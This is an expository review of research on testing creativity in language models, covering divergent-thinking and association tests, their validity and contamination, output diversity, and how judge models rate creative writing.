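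On average, a model gives a better single idea than a random person does, but someone who wants to collect 100 ideas and pick the best would do better to ask people. The model's lack of variety also matters when 100 users each ask it for help. Most of them get the same idea, though it may be better than what each would have thought of alone.

### People and GPT-5-mini

The example assumes that some of the ideas the model misses are good, but they could be mostly bad ones that a model should avoid. Moon, Johnson and colleagues tested this in *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* (October 2026, not yet peer reviewed). They took 481 lists of uses for a brick or a knife, written by 241 people, and had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini write a matching list for each, with the same number of uses.

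Their measure, called EDGE, scores how far an answer extends the range of ideas in a collection. Software converts every use into an embedding, finds clusters of similar uses, such as building things or weighing things down, and calculates two numbers for each use. The first is how isolated the use is from the dense clusters. Breaking up a brick to make dye, for example, is far from the usual ideas. The second is how poorly the use fits any single cluster, calculated as one minus its strongest cluster membership. A use with memberships of .9 and .1 in two clusters gets .1, while a use split evenly between them gets .5. The researchers' example of an idea that falls between clusters is playing "extreme Jenga" with bricks. They calculated both numbers with three embeddings, standardised them and averaged them over each list.

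People's lists scored about 1.3 standardised units higher than GPT-5-mini's. The researchers repeated the comparison 1,000 times with random samples of 120 lists from each side, and 95% of the differences were between 1.13 and 1.43. The same pattern appeared beyond the brick and knife tasks, in college admissions essays and in advice about a workplace dilemma.

To find out whether the unusual human ideas were good, Moon and colleagues compared each person's list with GPT-5-mini's lists alone. Human raters scored a list one standard deviation further from the model's only .03 standard deviations higher on originality, and CLAUS scored it .01 higher. On the AUT, the ideas that GPT-5-mini missed were therefore about as good as other human ideas. The admissions essays support the paper's title more strongly, since the corresponding figure for rated creativity there was .33.

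The originality scores were also a poor guide to which machine answers added something new. Among people's lists, those that extended the range of ideas got higher CLAUS scores (a standardised slope of .45), but among GPT-5-mini's lists, they got slightly lower ones (−.11). If the pattern is real, picking the model's highest-scoring answers would not select the ones that broaden the collection. The result could also arise because CLAUS is less accurate on a model's answers than on people's. Moon and colleagues couldn't check this because they had human ratings only for the human answers.

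### Collaboration and sameness across models

Moon and colleagues compared 193 people who listed uses for a fork on their own with 100 others who had GPT-4 in an adjacent window. The people working alone extended the range of ideas more, by 0.39 units, a much smaller gap than the one between people and GPT-5-mini. However, the researchers recruited the two groups separately instead of assigning people at random. The group with GPT-4 also had half a minute longer and listed more uses, about 11 per person compared with 7. These differences could explain some of the gap.

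Moon and colleagues cite two studies, Jiang and colleagues' *Artificial hivemind* (2025) and Wenger and Kenett's *Large language models are homogeneously creative* (2026), in which different models often gave similar answers to the same open-ended prompts. Using several models therefore helps less than it would if each repeated different ideas. Moon and colleagues also cite work by Patel and colleagues (2026) which suggests that newer models are becoming more alike. One possible reason is that developers increasingly train models on other models' output.

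Moon and colleagues tested this with Patel and colleagues' data, which contain one list of ten uses for a brick from each of 66 models. The human lists again extended the range of ideas more than the models' lists did, this time by 1.51 units. Answer length is unlikely to explain both results, because GPT-5-mini's uses in the earlier comparison were longer than people's (an average of 11 words against about 4), while the 66 models' uses averaged fewer than 2 words.

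The difference in prompts is a more serious problem. The people had been asked for unusual uses, but the 66 models were told only to list as many uses as they could think of, up to ten. A model that answers "doorstop" or "paperweight" has followed that instruction. The models may well share a narrow set of ideas, but a fair test would ask them for unusual uses too.

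## Do the tests measure creativity in a language model?

In most studies, language models score higher than the average person on the AUT and the DAT. These scores are evidence of creativity only if the tests have construct validity for language models. Almost all the evidence for the tests' validity comes from studies of people, and even for people it is modest.

### From word lists to creative achievement

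The argument that the DAT measures creativity in people relies on the AUT. People who do well on the DAT tend to do well on the AUT. Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026) put the correlation at about .32 to .51 in *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* People who do well on tests like the AUT, in turn, report slightly more creative achievements.

The link with achievement is weaker. Schapiro and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many earlier studies. Said-Metwaly, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Divergent Thinking and Creative Achievement*, found a correlation of about .17 with self-reported achievement, and Kyung Hee Kim (2008) found about .22. At these correlations, test scores account for only about 3% and 5% of the variation in achievement.

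Two positive correlations also don't guarantee a third. If the DAT correlates with the AUT at b, and the AUT correlates with achievement at c, the DAT's correlation with achievement can lie anywhere between

bc − √((1 − b²)(1 − c²)) and bc + √((1 − b²)(1 − c²)).

With b = .5 and c = .2, the correlation between the DAT and achievement could be anywhere from −.75 to .95. If the DAT is related to achievement only through what it shares with the AUT, the correlation is .5 × .2, or .1.

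Psychologists disagree about how much these weak correlations matter. John Baer argued in 2011 that divergent-thinking tests are misleading, and Schapiro and colleagues cite him for near-zero correlations between AUT scores and creative achievement. By contrast, Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026) write in *Beyond Divergent Creativity* that the DAT has strong validity in people, and they cite research linking semantic distance to creative behaviour outside the laboratory.

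Creative achievement depends on training, money, luck and years of work, so a test that takes a few minutes can't be expected to predict much of it. Intelligence tests predict it about as weakly as divergent-thinking tests do. *Time-on-task and instructions help humans to keep up with AI* (2025) notes that measures of creativity generally don't correlate strongly and can't easily replace one another. A low correlation with one measure therefore doesn't make a test worthless, but it is a reason not to treat any single score as a measure of creativity in general.

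### High scores without creativity

A test that works for people may not work for machines if it depends on a limitation that only people have. Schapiro and colleagues give the example of the digit span test, in which people repeat back a string of digits. The test is useful for measuring intelligence in people because their working memory is limited, but a computer can store a million digits without being intelligent.

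The DAT may have the same problem. Most people find it hard to search their whole vocabulary for unrelated words, so those who do it well may have an unusually flexible memory. A program can do it with simple arithmetic. Schapiro and colleagues wrote one that works as follows:

1. Choose a random word from a list of about 42,000 English nouns.
2. For every other noun, calculate its average cosine similarity to the words chosen so far.
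3. Add the noun with the lowest average.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are ten words.

Suppose the program has chosen "apple" and "tariff". "Comet" has similarities of .05 and .15 to them, an average of .10, and "moss" has similarities of .20 and .04, an average of .12. The program picks "comet" over "moss" because its average is lower. Computer scientists call this a greedy algorithm because it takes the best option at each step and never changes an earlier choice.

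Over 120 runs, the algorithm averaged 94.1 on the DAT, compared with 81.1 for 55 language models and 78.4 for people. The comparison with people is rough because the human scores come only from GloVe, the embedding that Olson and colleagues used, while the other scores are averages over three embeddings. The algorithm's 13-point lead over the models is more reliable, and is more than four times the standard deviation of the models' scores.

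The algorithm had direct access to the embeddings that determined its score, so its success doesn't show that language models use the same method. Schapiro and colleagues list three ways a model could get a high score: memorising a list of unrelated words, carrying out something like the greedy algorithm internally, or using a general ability to connect remote ideas. Only the general ability should also help it write a good story, and the score isn't enough to tell which of the three a model used.

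Even randomly chosen words score well. Nakajima and colleagues drew 500 lists of ten nouns from WordNet, a large database of English words, and compared them with lists from 15 language models. They scored the lists with Sentence-BERT embeddings because GloVe embeddings tend to exaggerate the distance between rare words. No model beat the random lists at any temperature. Chen and Ding had found in 2023 that random nouns generally scored highest.

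The researchers told the models to avoid specialised vocabulary but did not filter technical terms out of the random lists, which gave those lists an unfair advantage. Even so, a process with no creativity matched or beat every model. This matters less when testing people, who seldom choose words at random.

### Adding a cue word

Nakajima and colleagues argue that the DAT fails for language models because it measures only novelty. They cite research on a different task, in which people responded to a noun with a verb. Random verbs were the most novel but the least appropriate, common verbs were the most appropriate but the least novel, and creative verbs fell in between.

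Their Conditional Divergent Association Task (CDAT) therefore adds a cue word. The model has to list ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible but all associated with the cue. For "unity", Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote fragmentation, diversity, harmony, whole, difference, separation, aggregate, coalition, relationship and inclusion.

The researchers calculate novelty with the DAT formula. They calculate appropriateness by comparing each word with the cue:

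appropriateness = 100 × (1 + cos(cue, word)).

They average this over the first seven valid words on each list and then test, across 539 cues, whether the model's lists are more appropriate than random nouns. If they are, the model's CDAT score is its average novelty; otherwise, the model gets no score.

All 15 models passed at every temperature. The smaller models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, generally had higher novelty scores than the larger ones, whose words were closer to the cue. Nakajima and colleagues hypothesize that training larger models to follow instructions and behave safely makes their answers more predictable.

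Another possible reason is that the appropriateness test is too easy. The researchers calculated that about 11 lists would be enough to distinguish even the least appropriate model's words from random nouns, and they had more than 500 lists per model. A model can therefore pass with words only distantly related to the cue, and such words tend to raise its novelty. The smaller models may just have followed the cue less closely. Association with a cue is also a weak form of appropriateness, since "fragmentation" is related to "unity" but isn't useful for anything.

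The human comparison can't show whether the smaller models were more creative. It used 99 lists written by 11 people from the researchers' laboratory and personal networks, nine of them native Dutch speakers. Nakajima and colleagues treat it as exploratory.

### Chains of associations

Qiu and Hu (2025) present the Parallel Association Chain Evaluation (PACE) in *Deep Associations, High Creativity*. A model first names three words associated with a seed word. Each of the three then begins a separate chain, in which every new word should be associated only with the word just before it. In an example from Schapiro and colleagues, a chain that starts with "rock" continues with stone, pebble, beach, sand, hourglass, time, clock, alarm, fire and smoke.

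Each word's score is its average semantic distance from all the earlier words in the chain. The chain's score is the average over every word after the first:

PACE = (1 / (L − 1)) × Σ_i [ (1 / (i − 1)) × Σ_j (1 − cos(w_i, w_j)) ].

L is the number of words, i runs from 2 to L, and j runs over the words before word i. In a three-word chain, if the second word is .4 from the first, it scores .4. If the third is .8 from the first and .5 from the second, it scores the average of those distances, .65. The chain's score is the average of the two word scores, .525. A chain that keeps moving to new subjects scores higher than one that stays on the same subject.

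Qiu and Hu used 110 seed words to rank 30 models by PACE, then compared the result with rankings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. The rank correlation was .74 with the Arena ranking for creative writing and .66 with the one for all kinds of prompts. It was .51 with MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam covering many subjects, although only 23 of the models had scores. Qiu and Hu conclude that PACE reflects creativity more than general performance.

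The difference between .74 and .66 is small for 30 models. The researchers checked how stable each correlation was by resampling the seed words, but this doesn't show how much the result would change with different models. The difference was about half as large with GloVe (.53 and .49) as with FastText, the embedding they mainly used. Newer and larger Qwen models tended to have higher PACE scores, as they would if PACE largely measured general capability.

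Qiu and Hu also compared four leading models with people, using human data from a 2019 study by Kurt Gray and colleagues. The models scored about the same as a representative sample of American adults, and professional actors scored higher than both. The highest scores were .85 for people and .83 for models, and the lowest were .35 and .69. The actors' lead is some evidence that the task measures creativity in people. But the formula doesn't measure whether neighbouring words are associated, so a chain of random words could score well.

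### Comparing test scores with creative work

A more direct way to validate a test for language models is to check whether models with high scores also do better creative work. Schapiro and colleagues tried this on 55 instruction-tuned models from ten companies, using the DAT, the CDAT, PACE and a 30-item Remote Associates Test. They ran each model on the DAT 40 times at each of three temperatures.

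They then compared the results with scores on seven benchmarks. Three are for creative writing: Chatbot Arena's creative writing ranking, which is based on people's votes, and EQ-Bench and Mazur, which use judge models. Hivemind and NoveltyBench measure output diversity, with prompts such as "Tell me a riddle." In Kombine, the model has to combine unrelated things in original and useful ways, and in LiveIdeaBench it has to propose a scientific idea based on a single keyword.

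More capable models tend to do better at almost everything, so a test could predict writing quality just by measuring general capability. Psychologists have a similar problem with intelligence. *The Relationship between Intelligence and Divergent Thinking* by Gerwig, Miroshnik and colleagues (2021) combined 112 studies with 34,610 people and found a correlation of .25 between the two. Researchers therefore usually control for intelligence before they credit a result to creativity.

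Schapiro and colleagues did the equivalent for models by calculating two numbers for each pair of test and benchmark. Validity is the ordinary correlation between the two. Specificity is the correlation between the test score and the part of the benchmark score that MMLU-Pro doesn't predict. To find that part, they fit a line that predicts benchmark scores from MMLU-Pro scores, then subtracted each model's predicted score from its actual one. For example, a model with a predicted Arena rating of 1,350 and an actual rating of 1,390 has a remainder of 40. A test with high specificity gives high scores to models with large positive remainders.

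### A limit on specificity

Validity and specificity can't both be perfect if the benchmark itself depends on general capability. Let v be the test's validity, R the benchmark's correlation with MMLU-Pro, and a the test's correlation with MMLU-Pro. When R is positive,

specificity = (v − aR) / √(1 − R²).

Specificity is highest when a is as low as possible. But three correlations have to be consistent with one another, as in the chain from the DAT to achievement, so a can't be lower than vR − √((1 − v²)(1 − R²)). Substituting this value gives Schapiro and colleagues' limit, which they write in a form that also covers negative values of R:

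|specificity| ≤ v√(1 − R²) + |R|√(1 − v²).

Arena's creative writing ratings correlate with MMLU-Pro at .87. For a perfectly valid test, v is 1 and the second term is zero, which leaves √(1 − .87²), or about .49. Such a test matches the ratings perfectly, so it must also match the large part of them that reflects capability.

This limit had little effect on the results because none of the four tests was close to perfectly valid. PACE, for example, correlated with the Arena ratings at .71. The limit at that validity is .96, far above PACE's specificity of .41.

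### What the tests predicted

The table shows validity followed by specificity. An asterisk marks statistically significant specificity (p < .05). The number of models applies to validity; the specificity calculation includes fewer because some had no MMLU-Pro score.

| Benchmark | Models | DAT | CDAT | PACE | Remote Associates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena creative writing | 54 | .49 / .39* | .00 / .01 | .71 / .41* | .62 / .15 |
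| EQ-Bench creative writing | 35 | .76 / .53* | .04 / .01 | .71 / .30 | .44 / .08 |
| Mazur creative writing | 21 | .61 / .68* | .29 / .39 | .76 / .52* | .51 / .28 |
| Hivemind | 25 | .30 / −.01 | .25 / .31 | −.05 / .07 | −.24 / −.12 |
| NoveltyBench | 27 | .06 / .08 | .25 / .25 | .10 / .17 | −.02 / −.01 |
| Kombine | 20 | .69 / .32 | −.06 / −.26 | .70 / .22 | .58 / .14 |
| LiveIdeaBench | 28 | .23 / .20 | .05 / −.04 | .44 / .28 | .23 / .07 |

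The DAT was the only test that predicted all three writing benchmarks beyond what MMLU-Pro predicted, although a list of random nouns can score well on it. A test that is easy to cheat on can still be informative about models that don't cheat, just as an eye test is useful even though a patient could memorise the chart.

When Schapiro and colleagues controlled for capability, the Remote Associates Test's correlation with the Arena ratings fell from .62 to .15, and its correlation with Kombine fell from .58 to .14. They conclude that the test mostly measures general capability in language models, which is plausible because each question has one correct answer.

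PACE correlated with the Arena and Mazur scores at least as strongly as the DAT did, but its specificity on EQ-Bench was not significant. The CDAT did not significantly predict any of the seven benchmarks. Its appropriateness measure, which is used only to decide pass or fail, did better on its own, with a validity of .50 and a specificity of .33 on Arena. Adding a cue word to the DAT addresses a theoretical objection to the test but made it worse at predicting creative writing.

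### How strong the writing result is

The 55 models are not independent cases. Sixteen are from OpenAI, including GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, which probably share much of their training. If a company's training happens to produce both unusual nouns and popular stories, all its models strengthen the correlation, even if the two are otherwise unrelated. Some benchmarks also have small samples, such as Mazur with 21 models.

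The study also made many comparisons. The table alone has 28 specificity values, so one or two would probably be significant by chance even if none of the tests worked. Five were significant, all positive and on writing benchmarks, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole pattern. But none had a p-value below .001, and most or all of the five would probably fail a strict correction for 28 comparisons, which requires a p-value below about .0018.

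The DAT result also depends on the embedding. The table uses each model's average DAT score across GloVe, FastText and Sentence-BERT. With GloVe alone, the DAT's specificity was .29 on Arena, .31 on EQ-Bench and .55 on Mazur, and only the Mazur value was significant. Most studies use GloVe alone, so their version of the DAT has weaker support than the combined one.

The DAT's link with writing was weakest on Arena, the benchmark that uses people's votes. Its specificity was .39 there, compared with .53 and .68 on the two benchmarks that use judge models. The judge models may give higher scores to the same unusual vocabulary that raises DAT scores, or the difference may be due to the different sets of models and prompts. On Arena, MMLU-Pro scores account for about 76% of the variation in ratings. A specificity of .39 means the DAT accounts for about 15% of the rest, or roughly 4% of the total.

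The study shows that the DAT predicts something about models' writing that MMLU-Pro misses, but that may not be creativity. MMLU-Pro mostly tests knowledge and reasoning, which are only part of a model's general capability. The remainders could still reflect how well a model follows instructions or how recently its developer trained it, and the DAT could predict them for those reasons.

### Original lists, repeated words

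None of the four tests significantly predicted output diversity. Schapiro and colleagues distinguish point creativity (producing one answer that connects remote ideas) from distributional creativity (producing different answers from run to run). They suggest that a model can have one without the other, and call this jagged creativity.

GPT-5.4 is their clearest example. It had the highest DAT score of the 55 models, but at a temperature of 1 it included "quasar" in 39 of its 40 lists. Only 98 of the 400 words in those lists were different. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ranked fifth, used "justice" in all 40 lists. Cohere's Command R+ ranked 14th but used 351 different words, and its most common one, "galaxy", appeared in only seven lists.

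The repetition continued when the researchers set the temperature to 2, and GPT-5.4 used "quasar" every time. The higher setting may have had no effect on Claude, since Nakajima and colleagues report that the Claude models they used accepted temperatures only up to 1.

These examples are more convincing than the correlations with the diversity benchmarks. The researchers estimate that with about 20 models they could reliably detect only correlations of around .56 or more, so they could easily have missed a moderate link. The Hivemind scores were also approximate, because Schapiro and colleagues had to estimate them from a published table that sorted pairs of answers into ten ranges of similarity. An estimate could be off by as much as .05, while the models' scores ranged only from .11 to .23.

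The DAT's correlation with Hivemind was .30 among 25 models, but its specificity was −.01 among the 21 with MMLU-Pro scores. One of the four missing models was Command R+, which had a high DAT score and the highest Hivemind score. Its absence could explain much of the drop.

Schapiro and colleagues compared five models before and after instruction tuning to see where the repetition comes from. The average DAT score rose from 77.4 to 81.4, while the average number of different words in 40 lists fell from 296 to 97. Variety fell in all five models, but by widely different amounts. Llama 3.2 3B went from 341 words to 13 and used "basket" in every list, while Llama 3.1 8B went only from 331 to 236 and had a larger gain in its DAT score. The loss of variety did not always come with a higher score. Qwen2.5 7B went from 298 words to 120, and its DAT score fell from 79.4 to 76.1.

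## Test items and answers in the training data

AI researchers use the term contamination when a model's training data contain test items, answers or scoring material. A model that writes "quasar" in nearly every DAT list may have memorised a good list, and a model could also memorise uses for a brick. Stevenson and colleagues raised this problem in 2022, in the study where GPT-3's uses for objects were less original than students'. They also gave GPT-3 the Remote Associates Test and several insight problems, which are puzzles that people tend to solve through a sudden realisation. Some replies seemed to come word for word from journal articles or manuals, so the researchers thought GPT-3's training data probably contained many creativity tests.

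The researchers made this remark in passing about tests with fixed solutions, and they did not measure the effect. They did not report any copied answers on the AUT. No published study appears to have measured how much memorised material raises AUT scores, so the evidence is indirect.

### Four kinds of exposure

The first kind is exposure to the test item. AUT studies reuse the same objects. Haase and colleagues took their 16 objects from earlier research going back to 1960, and *CreativityPrism* (2025), a collection of creativity tests for language models, uses 21, including a brick, a fork and a paperclip. Craft websites also suggest uses for many of these objects. GPT-3's ideas for a tin can included a herb garden and a night light. It could have learned both from such sites without seeing a creativity test.

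A model may also have seen other people's answers. Stevenson and colleagues put English translations of their students' answers online. *Breaking Homogeneity* (2026) uses them as the human reference for a book, a fork and a tin can, so a recent model may have trained on the answers that researchers compare it with. *CreativityPrism* includes only objects with at least 20 answers that people have already rated, because its judge model needs them as examples. A model is therefore most likely to have seen answers for the objects that are easiest to score.

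The scorer's training data may also include the answers. Haase and Hanel's *Artificial muses* (2023) used five objects that were already in the training data of its automated scorer. If a chatbot repeats a published answer, the scorer may have learnt the human rating of that exact answer. The score would then be accurate for the answer, but it would not measure the chatbot's own creativity.

A model that has seen a test's scoring guide and norms, which describe how people usually answer and score, could use them to avoid common answers and write what raters like. The closest evidence comes from questionnaires on personality and values. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models on four of them. When they removed a key word from each item, GPT-5 supplied it 79% of the time, and the average model 39%. They also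 asked the models to pick answers that would earn a particular score. GPT-5 missed the target by an average of 0.10 points, while random choices on a five-point scale would miss by 1.73. But a model that understands the word "talkative" can work out which answer makes someone look extraverted, so hitting the target doesn't prove it has seen the scoring guide. On the AUT, a model may not need the guide, because some prompts describe what counts as creative. Stevenson and colleagues' prompt told GPT-3 that creative ideas strike people as "clever, unusual, interesting, uncommon, humorous, innovative, or different", and Haase and colleagues used almost the same words three years later.

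Advice in the training data on taking the test could help a model with any object. A model that has learnt to suggest a miniature version, a musical instrument and a piece of jewellery can do so for a fork, a shoe or a tyre. These answers fall into different categories and may sound original, although the model has only put a new noun into a template it had learnt. No study seems to have measured how such advice affects models' scores.

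### Why copying is hard to detect

When a test has an answer key, researchers can search for each question and its answer. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, searched the web for 513 questions from MMLU, the multiple-choice exam that preceded MMLU-Pro. They counted a question as contaminated if the search results contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences, and 13.8% did. An AUT item is usually just the name of an object and has no correct answer to search for.

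A high originality score can't rule out copying, because a copied answer can still be rare among people. In the data behind *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* (2026), 109 people gave 604 uses for a shoe, 532 of them different. If a model copied a use that only one of these people gave, the answer's rarity score would be 1 − 1/109, or .99. Some of the 532 uses are probably the same idea in different words. Grouping them would lower the scores of some copied answers, but many would still look original.

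### New and unpublished items

Researchers can try to avoid the problem by using items the model has not seen. Guzik, Byrge and Gilde (2023), in *The originality of machines*, chose the verbal Torrance test partly because its publisher keeps the questions private. They collected eight sets of answers from GPT-4 and 24 from students. Assistants copied out GPT-4's answers by hand, and the publisher's scorers marked all the sets without knowing which came from GPT-4.

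All eight GPT-4 sets ranked in the top 1% nationally for both originality and fluency, so GPT-4 may have scored well on originality partly because it gave more answers. The number of answers can't explain the result on the activity about an impossible event, where the scorers judged 95% of GPT-4's answers original, compared with 24% of the students'.

Guzik and colleagues say that GPT-4 had to generate its answers because the questions were not available to it. They wrote in Fortune (2023) that the publisher's secrecy "ensured" that GPT-4 could not have found past questions and answers online. They did not test this claim and may be too confident in it. Schools often use the Torrance tests to identify gifted children, so parents have a reason to look for practice questions and other people have a reason to post them. One of the test's six activities is an ordinary AUT, and its undisclosed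 object might be one that other researchers use.

A new test item prevents a model from recalling that item or answers to it, but the model may still recall the same ideas from other text. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) includes a Torrance-style task of listing uses for a bicycle inner tube. People have long reused inner tubes and written about it, so a model may have read about such uses even if it never saw the task. The paper also prints all its prompts, so later models may have seen the task itself.

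A better check would test people and a model on both well-known and new objects. If the model's lead over people were smaller on the new objects, exposure during training would be a likely reason for its higher scores on the well-known ones. Guzik and colleagues used only the private questions, so they couldn't make this comparison.

In 2025, Byrge, Guzik and Gilde wrote that AI results on tests like the AUT may "simply express the training" of models on data that included such prompts. For *Artificial Intelligence and the creative process*, they instead entered GPT-4o in an international problem-solving contest for school pupils. Its three entries averaged 7.6 out of 10 for creative strength, against 5.0 for 68 student teams, but the difference was not statistically significant. The contest asked how AI would affect people's lives. Many ideas about that have been published, so GPT-4o could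 have drawn on its training data here too.

### Looking for the source of an answer

Another check is to compare a model's answers with published human ones. An exact match on a long, strange answer would suggest copying, but a match on a common answer such as "doorstop" would not, because people come up with it independently. Researchers would need to test whether the model repeats published answers more often than a new group of people does by coincidence. Nobody seems to have done this for the AUT.

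Moon and colleagues came closest to testing for copying when they compared GPT-5-mini with people, but they measured the range of ideas instead. The model's narrower range suggests that it wasn't reproducing the human answers at random, but it could still have been repeating a few of them.

A web search can find sources for a model's ideas outside published test data. *On Recipe Memorization and Creativity in Large Language Models* (2025) used this method on recipes written by Mistral's Mixtral model. Some ingredients and cooking steps that first looked creative turned up in documents that Mixtral may have trained on. Such a match shows that the idea already existed, but not that the model took it from that document. A failed search doesn't show that the model invented the idea, because its training data may include pages that the search missed.

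Longer texts allow a stricter search. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) looked for 50-character strings that also appear on the internet and found that they made up a larger share of models' creative writing than of people's. Most AUT answers are too short for this method. The median human answer for a shoe was three words, and even "We can use a shoe as a hamster bed" has only 34 characters. Searching for shorter strings would match too many unrelated pages.

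### Rewording and repeated sampling

If a model has memorised a question, it may do worse when the wording changes. Reddy M and Karmakar reworded 100 MMLU questions to describe key people and things instead of naming them. The average accuracy of six models fell from 61.5% to 54.5%. This is weak evidence of memorisation because the indirect wording may have made the questions harder.

To check for memorised answers on the AUT, a researcher could ask for uses for "a small block of fired clay" instead of a brick. A lower originality score might mean that the model could no longer draw on memorised answers, or that the description prompted answers about pottery. People would also have to answer both versions, to show how much the wording affects scores when test answers haven't been memorised. The closest existing result is that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher on the DAT when the prompt named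 the test, but this doesn't show that the model had memorised any lists.

Repeated sampling shows which answers a model strongly favours. In *Characterising the Creative Process in Humans and Large Language Models* (2024), two models repeated themselves word for word on the brick task at low temperatures, and the researchers discarded those answers. But low temperatures and instruction tuning both reduce variety, so repetition alone is weak evidence that a model memorised its answers. The evidence would be stronger if a model repeated itself much more for a brick than for an equally familiar object that psychologists seldom use.

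### A quiz about the original wording

*CRESOWLVE* (Ismayilzada, Cuomao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with fixed answers, provides the most direct contamination check in a study of machine creativity. It collects 2,061 questions from *What? Where? When?*, a Russian quiz show in which teams of six have a minute to solve a puzzle. One question describes a gift that French craftsmen made for Thomas Jefferson from African materials. Two pieces are missing, perhaps removed to avoid embarrassing the representative of a republic. The gift is a chess set, and the missing pieces are the two kings.

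The questions come from a public Russian database, and Ismayilzada and colleagues translated them into English. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at its highest reasoning setting, answered 85.7% correctly in Russian and 76.0% in English. To see whether memorisation could explain the difference, the researchers took the 580 questions the model had solved only in Russian. They had GPT-4o write three versions of each, with some words changed, and then gave Gemini two multiple-choice quizzes.

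1. In the first quiz, options A, B and C were all altered versions, and D was "none of the above". Gemini chose A 187 times, B 60 times, C 47 times and D 273 times, and gave 13 invalid answers. It therefore tended to avoid B and C.
2. In the second quiz, the researchers put the original question in position B or C, so that a preference for certain positions could not help the model. Gemini picked the original 72%, 73% and 74% of the time in three runs.

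Ismayilzada and colleagues compare the average of 73% with a chance rate of 25%. The baseline may be even lower, since Gemini chose B and C only about 9% of the time each in the first quiz. The researchers conclude that Gemini had probably seen the questions in training, and that this is a plausible reason for its better results in Russian.

The evidence that Gemini recognised the originals is strong, but Gemini might have preferred them without having seen them before, because an expert's careful wording may read more naturally than GPT-4o's altered versions. The researchers could have tested this with unpublished questions. They also didn't quiz Gemini on the questions it had failed in Russian. If it recognised those just as often, seeing a question in training would not explain why it solved some and not others.

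The method suits *What? Where? When?* because each question has distinctive wording and a fixed answer, and the database stores the two together. A model that recognises the question has probably seen the answer too. An AUT prompt such as "brick" has no distinctive wording to recognise. A researcher could instead run the quiz on long, unusual human answers to the AUT to find out whether a model had seen a particular dataset. But this would not show that the model had used those answers in its own list, or that they had raised its score.

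### People also use memory

One reply to these concerns is that people also draw on memory during the AUT. Someone who suggests a doorstop has probably seen a brick used as one, and someone whose grandmother warmed beds with hot bricks can score high on originality without inventing anything. One theory behind the DAT treats easy recall of remote ideas as part of creativity. It would be unfair to let people, but not models, use what they know about bricks.

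A model can fairly use general knowledge about objects in a divergent-thinking test, but not published test answers. Researchers would have good reason to exclude a participant who had studied other people's uses for a brick the night before, however original their own answers looked. A model that has trained on published answers has had the same advantage.

The amount a model can recall also matters. Ismayilzada and colleagues point out that the quiz show's players have no internet access, while language models train on "effectively the entire web". Guzik and colleagues mention a distinction between psychological creativity (an idea is new to the person who has it) and historical creativity (it is new to everyone). The AUT checks for neither, but a person has read a limited amount about bricks. If they give a use that nobody else in a group of 100 gives, they may well have thought of it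 themselves. The same answer from a model is much weaker evidence that the model came up with it, because its training data may include many uses that none of the 100 people know.

Whether a model recalled or invented its answers matters to a researcher who uses the AUT to predict how well the model will handle a new material, because the model will have no published uses to recall. It doesn't matter to someone who just wants a use for leftover bricks.

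## How judge models grade creative writing

A story is harder to grade than a use for a brick because it may have hundreds of words, and readers can't easily separate its originality from its plot, characters and sentence quality. Human readers are also slow and expensive, so many creative writing benchmarks use judge models, which either grade one story at a time or compare two.

### One story, two procedures

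Suppose a model has to write a noir romance set at Coney Island in 1937. In the first procedure, a program gives the judge model the prompt, the story and a rubric (a list of criteria with a scale for each). The judge might give the story 9 out of 10 for following the instructions, 8 for its prose, 7 for its characters and 4 for originality, for an average of 7. A story that is decent in every respect and scores 7 on each criterion would get the same average as this well-written but unoriginal one.

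In the second procedure, the judge reads both stories and picks the better one. After many such comparisons, software converts each model's wins and losses into a rating. Many benchmarks use a version of the Elo system from chess, in which the chance that model A beats model B depends on the difference between their ratings:

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400)).

After each comparison, A's rating changes by K × (S − E_A), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, E_A is A's expected chance of winning, and K scales the change. If A has a rating of 1500 and B has 1400, E_A is 0.64. With K at 32, a win raises A's rating by only 11.5 points because A was the favourite. If the judge prefers B's story, A drops by 20.5 points to 1479.5 and B rises to 1420.5.

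When ratings are updated one comparison at a time, the order of the comparisons affects the result. The Bradley–Terry model avoids this by fitting all the comparisons together, using the same kind of curve. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) used it on FictionBench, a benchmark in which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 judged 40 pairs of stories seven times each. One model was rated 1181 against a baseline of 1000. The formula converts that gap to a 73.9% chance of winning, which is the win rate the paper reports.

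Pairwise comparison can separate models that get nearly the same rubric score. Motwani and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, in two ways. The two versions beat the original in 57.5% and 73.9% of the FictionBench comparisons, but scored 80.3 and 80.9 on a rubric-based benchmark. The two benchmarks use different prompts, so the grading method may not explain the whole difference. A rating based on pairwise comparisons only places a model relative to the others, so the highest-rated model may still be a dull writer.

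### EQ-Bench Creative Writing

EQ-Bench Creative Writing combines both procedures. In May 2025, EQ-Bench's website listed version 3 and labelled the earlier one "legacy", and Motwani and colleagues still used version 3 in 2026. According to the project's explanation, quoted in the Japanese guide *Creative Writing v3ってなんだ?* ("What is Creative Writing v3?"), the judge could no longer tell the top models apart in version 2. Version 3's prompts therefore target things language models do badly, such as humour, romance, tracking where people and objects are, and unusual first-person narrators.

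According to the guide, the test has five steps:

1. The model writes three stories for each of 32 prompts, 96 in all, at a temperature of 0.7.
2. The judge scores each story against a rubric.
3. Software uses the rubric scores to estimate a starting rating.
4. The judge compares the model's stories with those of models that have similar ratings. It picks a winner on each of nine criteria and marks the size of the win with one to five plus signs.
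5. Software updates the ratings, giving larger wins more weight, and repeats the comparisons until the ratings settle.

The software then rescales the ratings so that DeepSeek-R1 always has 1500 and the much weaker Ministral 3B always has 200. This stops the scale from drifting when new models are added.

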